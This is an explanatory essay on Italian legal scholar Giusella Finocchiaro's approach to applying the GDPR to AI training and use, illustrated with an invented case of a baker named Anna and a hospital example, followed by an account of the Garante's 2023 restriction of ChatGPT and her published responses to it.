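# Giusella Finocchiaro on data protection, the GDPR and AI, including the 2023 ChatGPT case

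## Giusella Finocchiaro and the data protection rules that apply to AI

Giusella Finocchiaro is an Italian legal scholar and practising lawyer who works on data protection, internet law and the law of artificial intelligence (AI). She is a professor at the University of Bologna and chaired the commission that drafted Italy's decree on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR is the European Union law that has governed the use of information about people since May 2018. Finocchiaro has also written about how it applies to AI, including ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT in 2023.

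Finocchiaro studied law at Bologna and received a doctorate from the European University Institute in Florence in 1996. According to the University of Bologna's *Curriculum vitæ et studiorum*, she became a researcher at Bologna in 1997 and a full professor in 2008, and directed a master's course there in security and privacy from 2003 to 2007. Her chair now covers private law and the law of the internet and AI, according to her university staff page, *Giusella Dolores Finocchiaro*. From 2014 to 2022 she chaired the working group on electronic commerce at UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law.

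Finocchiaro founded her own law firm in 2001, according to *Giusella D. Finocchiaro* (2026), a profile by the insurance group Unipol. Privacy is one of the firm's specialities, according to *Professoressa Giusella Finocchiaro*, a short University of Bologna biography. So she writes on data protection both as a scholar and as a lawyer who advises on it, which is relevant to her arguments about how much the rules should burden companies.

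The Ministry of Justice set up the GDPR commission on 14 December 2017, and its members started work on 4 January 2018, less than five months before the GDPR began to apply. As an EU regulation, the GDPR binds people directly, without a national law, but it leaves some choices to each country, and Italy also had to reconcile it with its 2003 Privacy Code. The commission wanted to repeal the Code altogether. According to the *Relazione illustrativa* (2018), the explanatory report on the draft, the GDPR displaced most of the Code anyway, and keeping the rest would have forced everyone to consult at least three texts. But the government's final decree, *D.Lgs. 10 agosto 2018, n. 101* (2018), "saves much of the Privacy Code", according to an analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

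The explanatory report also contrasts the two laws' approaches. The GDPR is based on accountability, so it often leaves the choice of measures to the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must assess the situation, choose the measures, and be able to prove that they were proportionate and effective. Finocchiaro had worked on this idea before the GDPR existed. Her firm's profile, Studio Legale Finocchiaro's *Giusella Finocchiaro*, mentions an international project on accountability-based privacy governance between 2008 and 2013.

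### Anna's data, from article to chatbot

An invented case shows where the rules apply to AI. A local newspaper reports that Anna, a baker with no public role, has sold her shop after thirty years. An AI company copies the article and an enormous number of other web pages to train a language model. When a user later asks the company's chatbot about Anna, it falsely answers that she went bankrupt.

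The GDPR applies whenever someone processes personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom the law calls the data subject. The article contains personal data because it names Anna. This is true even though the news is public and harmless. *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, explains that the definition covers all kinds of information, including opinions. Deleting Anna's name might not take the article outside the GDPR. A person stays identifiable as long as someone could single her out by means reasonably likely to be used, and the town may have had only one baker who sold their business that year.

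It is harder to say whether the trained model still contains Anna's data. Training adjusts a large set of numerical weights, which do not normally store the article as a document that anyone could open. The Irish authority referred the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract the training data about a person directly, or obtain them through queries, even by accident. Authorities have to judge this model by model. The Board added that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate, because the model infers them statistically. The sentence about the bankruptcy is therefore information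 relating to Anna even though it is false.

The AI company is the controller because it chose to collect the pages and decided how to use them. If it had paid another firm to scrape the web on its documented instructions, that firm would normally be a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. A bank that later uses the finished model to assess its own customers becomes the controller for those customers' data.

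### What entitles the company to use the article

All processing needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is the best known, and nobody asked Anna for hers. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted in July 2026 for public consultation, treat consent as a poor fit for scraping because the company has no relationship with the people on the pages and most probably cannot reach each of them beforehand. Publication does not amount to consent either. Even if the newspaper had no robots.txt file, which site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away, the company could not treat that as permission from Anna.

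Private companies therefore mostly rely on legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent under three conditions. First, the company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB accepts that developing a conversational assistant can qualify. Second, the processing must be necessary, so the company must consider whether something less intrusive would work equally well, such as a narrower crawl or replacing Anna's name with a placeholder. Third, Anna's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest.

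Most of the uncertainty lies in the last condition, the balancing test. The result depends largely on what Anna could reasonably expect. The EDPB generally considers that people who have themselves made information visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to process it. Here a journalist published the article, not Anna, which weakens the company's position. In the company's favour, the news is not intimate, and the company can improve its chances by adding safeguards beyond those the law already requires. Two of the EDPB's examples show how much these safeguards matter. A developer that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and does nothing to prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A developer of a text generator generally can if it uses only freely accessible content that people have manifestly made public, limits memorisation, restricts problematic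 outputs and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights.

If the article had mentioned that Anna sold the shop because of an illness, the company would also have to deal with Article 9, which in principle prohibits processing health data and other special categories of data, even when there is a legal basis under Article 6. A large crawl will almost inevitably collect some such data. To address this, the EDPB draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment on search engines in which the EU's Court of Justice applied the prohibition within the limits of the operator's responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The Board would extend that reasoning to AI training only case by case, where the collection is incidental and the developer filters the data, deletes any special-category data the filters miss and blocks it in the outputs.

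Legislators may settle part of the dispute about legal basis. In October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position on a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that it includes a new GDPR article that would expressly let companies develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The text is not law, and the European Parliament will probably not adopt its own position until February 2027.

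### What the company owes Anna

Even with a legal basis, the company has other duties. Articles 12 to 14 require it to inform people in clear and plain language. Article 13 covers data collected from the person concerned, such as what a user types into the chatbot. Article 14 covers data from other sources and applies to Anna. The company would have to tell her who it is, why and on what legal basis it uses her data, where it found the data and what rights she has.

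A company can hardly write to everyone whose name appears in a web crawl, and Article 14 makes an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company must then at least publish the information. According to the EDPB, a developer that gathers twenty years of forum and social media posts without direct identifiers may use the exception, but one that collects recent discussions among 5,000 people, with names and email addresses, must inform each of them. Anna's case falls between these examples. The company has no address for her, but the article identifies her by name, and the developer in the first example had left out pages that directly identified people.

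Purpose limitation, in Article 5, requires a controller to collect data for specified purposes and not to reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The newspaper used Anna's name to report local news, and the AI company uses it to train a model. According to *AI Meets the GDPR*, it remains unclear whether scraping is further use of the old data, which would require a compatibility test, or a new collection, which would need its own legal basis. In either case, public availability does not make data free for any use. The Italian, Greek, French and British authorities all fined Clearview AI, which scraped photographs from the internet for a facial recognition service.

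The EDPB reads data minimisation as allowing a company to train a language model on very large volumes of data, provided that it leaves out personal data it does not need. The company should set its collection criteria before the crawl starts, skip sites that clearly oppose scraping, and filter out details such as telephone numbers. A model can presumably learn how Italians write about bakeries without learning a particular person's surname. But a company that wants its chatbot to answer questions about named people can argue that it needs the names, so which data counts as necessary depends largely on the purpose the company chooses.

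The false answer about Anna also concerns the accuracy principle, which requires personal data to be correct and, where necessary, up to date. The EDPB applies this principle to a model's output if the developer expects the model to produce personal data. It recommends reliable sources, timestamps and spot checks before training. These measures would not have helped Anna, because the article was correct and the error arose when the model generated the answer. The company therefore has to test and correct outputs as well.

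Anna also has rights under the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). Article 16 gives her the right to have inaccurate data corrected. Because the company relies on legitimate interest, she can object under Article 21 for reasons specific to her situation. The company must then stop using her data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. Under Article 17 she can demand that the company erase her data, for example if her objection succeeds or the company processed the data unlawfully. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information.

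In practice these rights work much better on a dataset than on a model. The company can delete the article from its files in minutes, but the EDPB acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. They can retrain it, which is expensive, or block certain answers with an output filter, which leaves the weights unchanged. The Board says "unlearning" methods may become an alternative. Anna could avoid the problem by objecting before the crawl, and the Board suggests opt-out lists for this, but she would first have to know that the company exists and is collecting data.

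### Who enforces the rules

Each member state has at least one independent supervisory authority, which can investigate, order a company to change or stop its processing, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Italy's authority is the Garante. Anna can complain to the Garante, which has nine months to decide under the 2018 decree, or she can go to court. The EDPB's opinions and guidelines help the authorities apply the law consistently but do not strictly bind companies or judges.

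The GDPR handles cross-border cases through a one-stop-shop. If the AI company has its main EU establishment in Dublin and offers the chatbot across Europe, the Irish authority leads the investigation. Anna can still file her complaint in Italy. The Irish authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and the Garante has four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If the Irish authority does not accept the objection, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. In urgent cases, the Garante may take provisional measures that apply in Italy for up to three months.

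The company gains one main point of contact, but a great many cases go to the same place. Chambers' *GDPR Check-Up Coming Soon*, a lawyer's commentary, describes Ireland as a bottleneck with enormous delays in investigations and decisions, because almost all the big companies have their headquarters there.

Under Article 3(2), the GDPR also applies to companies with no establishment in the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the Union, even free of charge, or monitor their behaviour there. Article 27 generally requires these companies to appoint a representative in a member state. Because a representative is not an establishment, they have no lead authority, and each national authority can act on its own territory. If Anna's chatbot came from a company with offices only in California, the Garante and its counterparts in other countries could each proceed against the company directly.

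### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates AI systems and models whether or not they involve personal data. It prohibits some uses of AI, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and imposes documentation and transparency duties on providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. The Council gave final approval to changes to the Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and Cornelißen notes that later deadlines for some of the duties have applied since July.

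Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a company that complies with one law may still break the other. The Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, which might help Anna find out that the company had used newspaper sites. But the GDPR still determines whether the company was entitled to use the article about her, and what it must do about the false claim of a bankruptcy.

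## How Finocchiaro applies the GDPR to AI training and use

Finocchiaro worked out her approach to cases like Anna's before chatbots were in common use. Her article on AI and data protection came out in the Italian law journal *Giurisprudenza italiana* in 2019, according to the references in Franca's (2022) *Il trattamento dei dati nelle sperimentazioni di intelligenza artificiale*. A Portuguese translation, Finocchiaro's *Inteligência artificial e proteção de dados pessoais* (2023), followed. In between, she and Laura Greco wrote a chapter on who counts as the controller when someone processes personal data with AI.

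### Existing law comes first

Finocchiaro thinks the legal study of AI is above all a question of method. In her view, lawyers should first classify a new phenomenon under existing rules and work out the consequences of breaking them, then ask whether it needs a rule of its own. She criticizes a tendency, encouraged by the media, to demand a new law for every new kind of wrong. She finds this understandable in people without legal training but considers it a failure of method in lawyers.

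This method is mostly interpretation. Finocchiaro argues that lawyers should search the legal system as a whole for an answer, not just look for the one provision that describes the facts in front of them. For example, the GDPR has no article on chatbots, but its general rules on controllers and accuracy already cover the chatbot's false statement that Anna went bankrupt. After applying those rules, a lawyer might still conclude that Anna's remedies are too weak, but would then know which remedy is missing.

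Finocchiaro does not assume that existing law is adequate, and in *The regulation of artificial intelligence* (2023) she asked for new EU rules on some points, including liability. Franca cites the 2019 article for the view that the GDPR's individual-based model is insufficient for big data. Franca also describes the related criticism that the GDPR's safeguards are designed for a single controller, whereas large datasets often pass through a chain of controllers, each with its own purposes.

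In that paper, Finocchiaro also favoured the GDPR's accountability principle because it lets controllers adjust their measures as the technology changes. She considered the proposed AI Act's approach too rigid because the legislator decides in advance, from today's perspective, which future systems are high-risk and what to do about them. She also pointed out that the proposal gave individuals no new instruments, so they would still depend largely on GDPR rights such as access and erasure. Palmerini (2025), in *Data protection law and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, finds only two individual remedies in the final Act, a right to complain and a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

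### Balancing data protection against the need for data

The 2019 article is about balancing the right to data protection against AI developers' need for large amounts of data. Finocchiaro returned to the subject in a 2024 conference talk. According to the summary in Studio Legale Finocchiaro's *GDPR DAY 2024* (2024), the digital economy runs on data, and a fundamental right under Article 8 of the EU Charter also protects personal data. This balance is broader than the legitimate interest test, which concerns one controller's processing, and it comes up whenever the GDPR's wording allows both a stricter and a looser reading. Finocchiaro's headings cover several such cases: anonymous data, data quality, purpose, automated decisions and liability.

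The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a wide definition of anonymity lets developers use more data without having to comply with it. Two later decisions differ on how wide that definition should be.

The first is the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, under which a trained model may itself contain personal data. In July 2024 the Hamburg authority had argued otherwise, on the grounds that a language model's tokens and numerical values do not meaningfully correspond to information about identifiable people (G'sell 2025, *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*). On that view, Anna could complain about the chatbot's output but not about the model's weights. The EDPB instead makes anonymity depend partly on how well the model resists attack. In a model inversion attack, for example, someone uses a second model to reconstruct training data from the first one's outputs.

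The other decision is *EDPS v SRB*, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) ruled on pseudonymised data, where a code replaces the name and someone keeps the key. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in coded form. The Court held that such data stay personal for the Board, which can link the codes to names, but may not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. The Board still had to tell people at the outset who would receive their comments. The case arose under the parallel regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

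*Pseudonimizzazione e dati personali* (2025), by lawyers at Bird & Bird, discusses this as a "dynamic" definition of personal data. Finocchiaro's page on the Studio Legale Finocchiaro site lists an October 2025 post whose title translates as "Anonymous data, the EU judges widen the definition". The ruling fits her method, because the Court made more data available for uses such as AI training without a change in the legislation. It is less helpful to a company that scrapes the web, because the article the company copies contains Anna's name.

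**Data quality.** Developers and data subjects seem at first to both want high-quality data. In their chapter for Pajno, Donati and Perrucci's (2022) *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto*, Finocchiaro and Greco see a clear correspondence between the AI Act proposal's requirement that data be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" and the GDPR's requirement that data be correct and up to date.

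The correspondence is only partial because, as Palmerini notes, the GDPR's accuracy principle does not cover representativeness. Suppose a company trains a recruitment system on its past hires, most of them men. Even if every record is accurate, the system may still learn to favour men. To correct this, the company might have to collect more data about women, which is in tension with data minimisation.

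The GDPR requires controllers to state their purposes in advance, but machine learning often searches for correlations before anyone knows what they will be useful for. Some scholars consider the two irreconcilable. Palmerini describes a more recent view that courts and authorities can reconcile them by interpretation. On this view, data minimisation is relative, and the amount of data a controller may use depends on its goal. For instance, a lender that assesses many variables may be able to give credit to people with no credit history, whom conventional scoring penalises.

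This is close to Finocchiaro's approach, and probably the best argument for it. But the approach gives a lot of discretion to whoever words the purpose, because "assessing loan applications" limits a company much more than "improving our services".

### Automated decisions and the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent, and Franca describes them as fairly wide.

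In *Strumenti e consapevolezza necessari per proteggere i diritti degli europei*, a newspaper column of 28 April 2023, Finocchiaro, the journalist Luca De Biase and the law professor Oreste Pollicino concede that Article 22 of the GDPR is hard to interpret, but say it goes "well beyond" the protection of personal data because it states a principle about AI applications. This seems right, because most of the GDPR regulates what happens to data, whereas Article 22 limits how much power over people an organisation may hand to a machine. An automated refusal of a loan can infringe it even if all the data in the file is correct and lawfully obtained.

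Palmerini likewise calls Article 22 a cornerstone, and the first tool available against algorithmic discrimination. One example is a 2023 case before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal about algorithms that Uber and Ola Cabs used to assess drivers and deactivate their accounts. But Article 22 covers only decisions, so it does not apply when a chatbot tells a curious neighbour that Anna went bankrupt.

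In the same column, the three authors wrote that Europe lacked rules to ensure unequivocally that AI applications are explainable and that someone is liable for them. The Court of Justice has since narrowed the gap on explainability. In December 2023 it held that a credit agency's score can itself be a "decision" if the lender relies heavily on it, so a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another formally make the decision. The Court went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must show the information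 to the authority or court, which then weighs secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

Palmerini concludes that the ruling allows a genuine right to an explanation. The judges based that right on Article 15, which already entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when the column appeared. On this point, Finocchiaro's 2019 method holds up better than her 2023 complaint about missing rules. But the GDPR had applied for almost seven years before the Court settled the question, and until then companies could reasonably disagree about what they had to tell people.

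### Liability

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for compensating anyone they harmed. It dropped the idea in 2020. Finocchiaro and Greco agree with that decision because a program owns nothing, so a victim would get no money even if a court held it liable. They also think it is misleading to apply concepts such as intent and negligence to software.

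In *The regulation of artificial intelligence*, Finocchiaro called for a new general model of liability for losses caused by AI. She thought the directive proposed by the European Commission in September 2022 was too modest because it harmonised only some rules on the burden of proof. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

In this case interpretation can fill only part of the gap. Palmerini recommends making more use of Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for damage from an infringement. That could help someone whom a company profiled unlawfully, but not a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot if no data protection rule was broken. Article 82 claims are also directed at controllers and processors, so the claimant has to know which company had which role.

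### Who is the controller?

In their chapter, Finocchiaro and Greco argue that AI cannot be a controller or processor because both roles require someone who can bear responsibility. They therefore look for the controllers and processors among the people and companies that build, train, sell and use the system. They conclude that the controllers are those with actual decision-making power over the personal data that go into the AI system.

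They apply this test to the roles in the 2021 proposal for the AI Act:

- The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, is a controller when it determines which personal data the system collects and analyses. This includes data for design, training and testing, which may differ from the data the finished product handles.
- The user, which the final Act calls the deployer, is a controller as long as it controls the input data.
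- Importers and distributors seem to have no say over the data, as they only bring the product to market and check its paperwork.
- Outside firms that collect or store data on instructions from a provider or user are processors.

Each party's role depends on what it does, whatever the contract calls it. A processor has some freedom over practical matters, such as the choice of hardware, and can bring in a sub-processor if the controller authorises it. But under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that itself determines the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. Two companies that make these decisions together are joint controllers and must agree who informs people and who answers their requests. If each decides for itself, they are separate controllers, even if they work with the same data.

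Finocchiaro and Greco defend the result on grounds of accountability, because it places the risk on whoever can best assess it and will have to justify the measures chosen.

### A hospital that shares scans with its supplier

Suppose a hospital licenses a model that looks for signs of cancer in chest scans. The supplier runs the model on its own servers and keeps the scans to retrain it. The test gives different results for different parts of this arrangement.

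| Processing | Who decides about the data | Roles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original training on scans from other clinics | Supplier | Supplier is controller |
| Analysing a patient's scan for the hospital | Hospital | Hospital is controller, supplier is processor |
| Retraining a version for this hospital only, on its instructions | Hospital | Hospital is controller, supplier is processor |
| Retraining the product that the supplier sells to everyone | Supplier | Supplier is controller |
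| A shared project in which both choose the scans and the goal | Both | Joint controllers |

I would expect most of the trouble in the fourth row. The contract may describe the supplier as a processor throughout, but once the supplier uses the scans to improve its own product, it is pursuing its own purpose. It then needs its own legal basis and, since these are health data, an exception under Article 9. The hospital also needs a justification for giving the supplier the scans. The exception that allows a hospital to use health data for diagnosis does not obviously extend to a supplier's product development.

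National law may make this easier. In September 2025, Italy adopted Law 132/2025, which Zorzi Giustiniani (2025) describes in *La legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale e la sentenza della Corte di Giustizia* as a framework law on AI. According to the title of another post that Studio Legale Finocchiaro lists on her page, the Italian law is moving towards simplification, especially in health care.

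The hospital might instead replace patients' names with codes before sending the scans, and keep the key. After *EDPS v SRB*, the scans remain personal data for the hospital, which must still tell patients about the supplier. They may not be personal data for the supplier if it has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. In that case, the supplier would be neither controller nor processor, and the GDPR would not apply when it retrained its model on the scans. This is consistent with the 2022 chapter, under which the provider is a controller only if the data are personal. Much would depend on what else the supplier receives, because a scan with a date, a postcode and a rare diagnosis may identify a patient even without a name.

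Opinion 28/2024 adds a duty that the chapter's test does not make clear. The hospital had no say in the original training data, so it is not the controller for that training. But the EDPB expects anyone who deploys another company's model to make an appropriate assessment, as part of their own accountability, of whether the developer trained it unlawfully. The hospital should at least ask where the earlier scans came from. If the model is anonymous, violations during training should not affect the lawfulness of running it, though the GDPR still applies to new patients' scans.

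Patients may also want to know why the model flagged them, or failed to. If the hospital lets the model alone decide who gets a follow-up appointment, Article 22 applies, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an explanation that a patient can understand. A radiologist's signature may not change this if the radiologist nearly always follows the score. The duty falls on the hospital as controller, but the supplier has most of the relevant knowledge, so the contract should require the supplier to help.

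### The case that the GDPR does not fit generative AI

Other scholars doubt that interpretation can do this much. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Data Protection Law And Vice Versa*, Paal argues that the GDPR's main principles seem to conflict directly with how AI works, and proposes considering a separate legal basis for AI. The Digital Omnibus amendment that the member states support would partly provide one. In Italy, Diurni and Riccio conclude that existing regulation is inadequate, based on the Garante's investigation of ChatGPT and the political debate around it.

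G'sell makes the argument in the most detail. Like the EDPB, she sees obstacles to obtaining consent for scraping and to erasing data from a trained model. She adds that the outcome of a legitimate interest assessment is hard to predict, and that even "unlearning" methods require the developer to find the relevant data first.

Accuracy is her strongest example. A man in Norway complained to the authority, with support from the privacy organisation NOYB, after ChatGPT allegedly accused him of murdering two of his children. In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could only block all personal data about him, which would unjustifiably restrict freedom of expression. G'sell infers that compliance appears unattainable, because developers cannot prevent false outputs or systematically correct them.

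I don't think that follows. Article 5 requires "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data, which is less than a guarantee that a model never makes mistakes. A company that blocks a false murder accusation as soon as it learns of it, and tests whether the block works, might meet this standard even if it cannot correct the model's weights. The objection about uncertainty is harder to answer. Within six months of each other, Hamburg and the EDPB applied the same definition of personal data and disagreed about whether a model can contain any. Finocchiaro's method gives lawyers a starting point, but a developer that has to decide today whether to train on Anna's article cannot wait for the Court of Justice to settle the question.

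## The 2023 restriction of ChatGPT in Italy and her response

In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. Finocchiaro commented on the case as it unfolded, in newspaper columns she wrote with colleagues.

### From the data breach to the order

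On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations instead of their own. OpenAI confirmed this and said users might also have seen other people's names and email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of the cards used to pay for ChatGPT Plus. The Garante learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation on its own initiative, according to its final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

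The breach prompted the investigation, but the order of 30 March does not mention it. The text is available in Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, a page that sets two machine translations side by side. The Garante gave four grounds, each in a sentence or two:

- OpenAI gave no information to users, or to the other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no suitable legal basis for collecting and processing personal data to train its algorithms.
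- The personal data it processed were inaccurate, because ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts.
- It did not check users' ages, although its own terms reserved the service for people aged 13 or over. Younger children could therefore receive answers unsuited to their development.

The legal basis ground had the widest implications, because other developers also train language models on text from the web. A company can add a privacy notice or an age check without changing its model.

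Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list Articles 5, 6, 8, 13 and 25 of the GDPR as those the Garante considered breached. Two of them fit the findings poorly. Article 13 protects users but not someone like Anna, whose data came from a newspaper. Article 8, which sets conditions for children's consent, applies only where a service relies on consent.

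The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued the order alone, under a rule for cases too urgent to convene the four-member panel. The panel had to ratify the order within 30 days or it would lapse, and did so on 8 April. Stanzione did not explain in the order why the panel could not meet first. He gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done and to respond to the findings.

### A restriction on data processing

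The order restricted OpenAI's processing of personal data under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority limit or ban such processing. OpenAI could still develop language models, and could offer them in Italy if it did so without the data the order covered.

The Garante itself blurred this distinction. In its press release, *Artificial intelligence*, it used the phrase "blocks ChatGPT" in the headline but described a temporary restriction on processing Italian users' data in the text. The English version, which appears in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), has the same mismatch.

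It was OpenAI that closed the service. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and stop offering ChatGPT in Italy, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). (The Garante is independent of the government.)

The jurist Vitalba Azzollini argues in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, a newspaper article of 5 April, that OpenAI could have continued the service without the data in question, and that it probably closed it because it could not isolate those data. If so, she points out, OpenAI also could not correct or delete one person's data on request, which the GDPR requires.

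Her inference about individual rights is a good one, but OpenAI's option of carrying on in Italy without processing personal data seems mostly theoretical. ChatGPT had user accounts with names and email addresses, and what people type into a chatbot is often personal data too. In practice, the order suspended the service in Italy, even though legally it applied only to data processing.

Closing the service also did little for people who had never used it. If Anna's article was in the training data, it stayed there, and a user in Paris could still ask about her. Read literally, the order covered her data too, because it applied to all data subjects in Italy. The press release described a narrower restriction, on Italian users' data.

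### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and the panel held a videoconference with OpenAI's top managers two days later. In letters of 6 and 7 April the company asked the Garante to lift the restriction. The Garante replied with nine conditions, set out in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the restriction once OpenAI had met seven of them, and set a deadline of 30 April. OpenAI reported back on 28 April.

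| Subject | What the Garante required | What OpenAI reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information about training | A notice for users and non-users, including the logic of the processing and their rights | A published privacy policy on training |
| Objections to the use of data from third parties | An online tool, open to non-users | A form for objection and erasure |
| False statements about people | A tool for correction or, where technically impossible, erasure | Research on correction continuing, requests accepted by form or email |
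| Notice at registration | A link that people can read before they sign up | Links on the home, login and registration pages |
| Legal basis for training on users' data | Consent or legitimate interest, with no reference to contract | Legitimate interest |
| Objections by users | An easily accessible tool, if OpenAI chose legitimate interest | An opt-out form |
| Age | An age gate that excludes minors by declared age | A minimum age of 13, with users under 18 confirming parental consent |

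The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. It also had to submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May and start implementing it by 30 September.

The Garante's position on the legal basis for training changed considerably in twelve days. In March it found no suitable basis. In April it let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interest, in line with the accountability principle, but reserved the power to review the choice, as Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) explains. It ruled out contract, presumably because a company can answer a user's question without also training on that question.

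This condition concerned only users' data. The Garante did not name an acceptable legal basis for using data from third parties, which would include scraped web pages. It did require a right to object, which suggests legitimate interest as the basis.

Two of OpenAI's answers did not meet the conditions as written. The company had no working method for correcting false statements, and it let in teenagers whom the age gate was meant to exclude. ChatGPT still returned on 28 April, while the investigation continued. In its statement that day, quoted in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante noted that OpenAI had made more information available to European users and non-users. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* adds that the regulator still wanted the age verification system and the information campaign.

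The campaign soon caused a new dispute. In May OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and bought space in two dailies. The Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed the content with the regulator beforehand.

### The column of 1 April

Finocchiaro and Oreste Pollicino responded in the business newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore* on 1 April, two days after the order. They traced two of the violations to a weak privacy culture and warned that separate action by national authorities could fragment Europe. They urged EU lawmakers to act because the AI Act proposal had not foreseen generative AI.

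OpenAI's later statements to the Garante lend some support to the point about culture. The GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. According to Garante Privacy's 2024 decision, the first draft of OpenAI's assessment dates from 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's public launch. A weak privacy culture could also explain a missing notice, since any company can write one. It explains the missing legal basis less convincingly, because even specialists disagreed about what entitles a developer to train on scraped data.

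The warning about fragmentation had a legal cause. Lucio Scudiero notes in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante* (2023), also published on 1 April, in *Il Foglio*, that OpenAI had a representative in the EU but no establishment. The one-stop-shop therefore did not apply, so the authorities of all 27 member states could have issued their own orders without coordinating. Scudiero hoped they would not, because he thought shared problems needed a common response.

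On 13 April, within two weeks of the Italian order, the EDPB announced a task force on ChatGPT as a consequence of it, according to Orlando (2023). The unilateral order that prompted Finocchiaro and Pollicino's warning therefore led to some of the coordination they wanted, although a task force helps authorities share information but cannot decide a case for them.

On 24 February, five weeks before the Garante's order, Finocchiaro, De Biase and Pollicino (2023) observed in *L'entusiasmo generativo, gli interrogativi etici e il rischio disinformazione* that the AI Act proposal classed ChatGPT as neither prohibited nor high-risk. Its provider would mainly have had to tell users that they were dealing with an AI system. The proposal did not address disinformation, or the logic by which such a system produces its answers, which they thought the GDPR covered in part. They asked who would deal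 with these problems, and with what powers. The Garante partly answered this question when it issued the order under powers it already had.

### A critic and a defender of the order

Scudiero was more critical of the order, which he called disruptive and described as a decision to ban ChatGPT from Italy. In his view, Stanzione had in effect granted the moratorium on generative AI that Elon Musk and others had requested in an open letter a few days earlier.

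The comparison between the letter and the Garante's order is weak. According to De Biase and colleagues, the letter called for a moratorium on developing new models like GPT-4. The Garante's order concerned personal data in one country and did not stop OpenAI from developing anything. Scudiero himself granted that the order had reminded the public that Europe already regulated AI through data protection law, a view close to Finocchiaro's starting point.

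His argument about age checks is stronger. To keep children out, a service has to learn more about everyone, often with the help of AI. The Garante had issued a similar order against TikTok in early 2021, and to get it lifted, the company promised to consider using AI to identify users under 13. Scudiero expected OpenAI to face the same paradox, and it did. In September 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it would use an outside company, Yoti. Users could show Yoti an identity document or take a selfie, from which its software would estimate their age with an absolute error of 1.79 years, which is large enough to matter when the cut-off is 13. Yoti promised not to pass any data from the checks to OpenAI, which reduces the loss of privacy but does not eliminate it.

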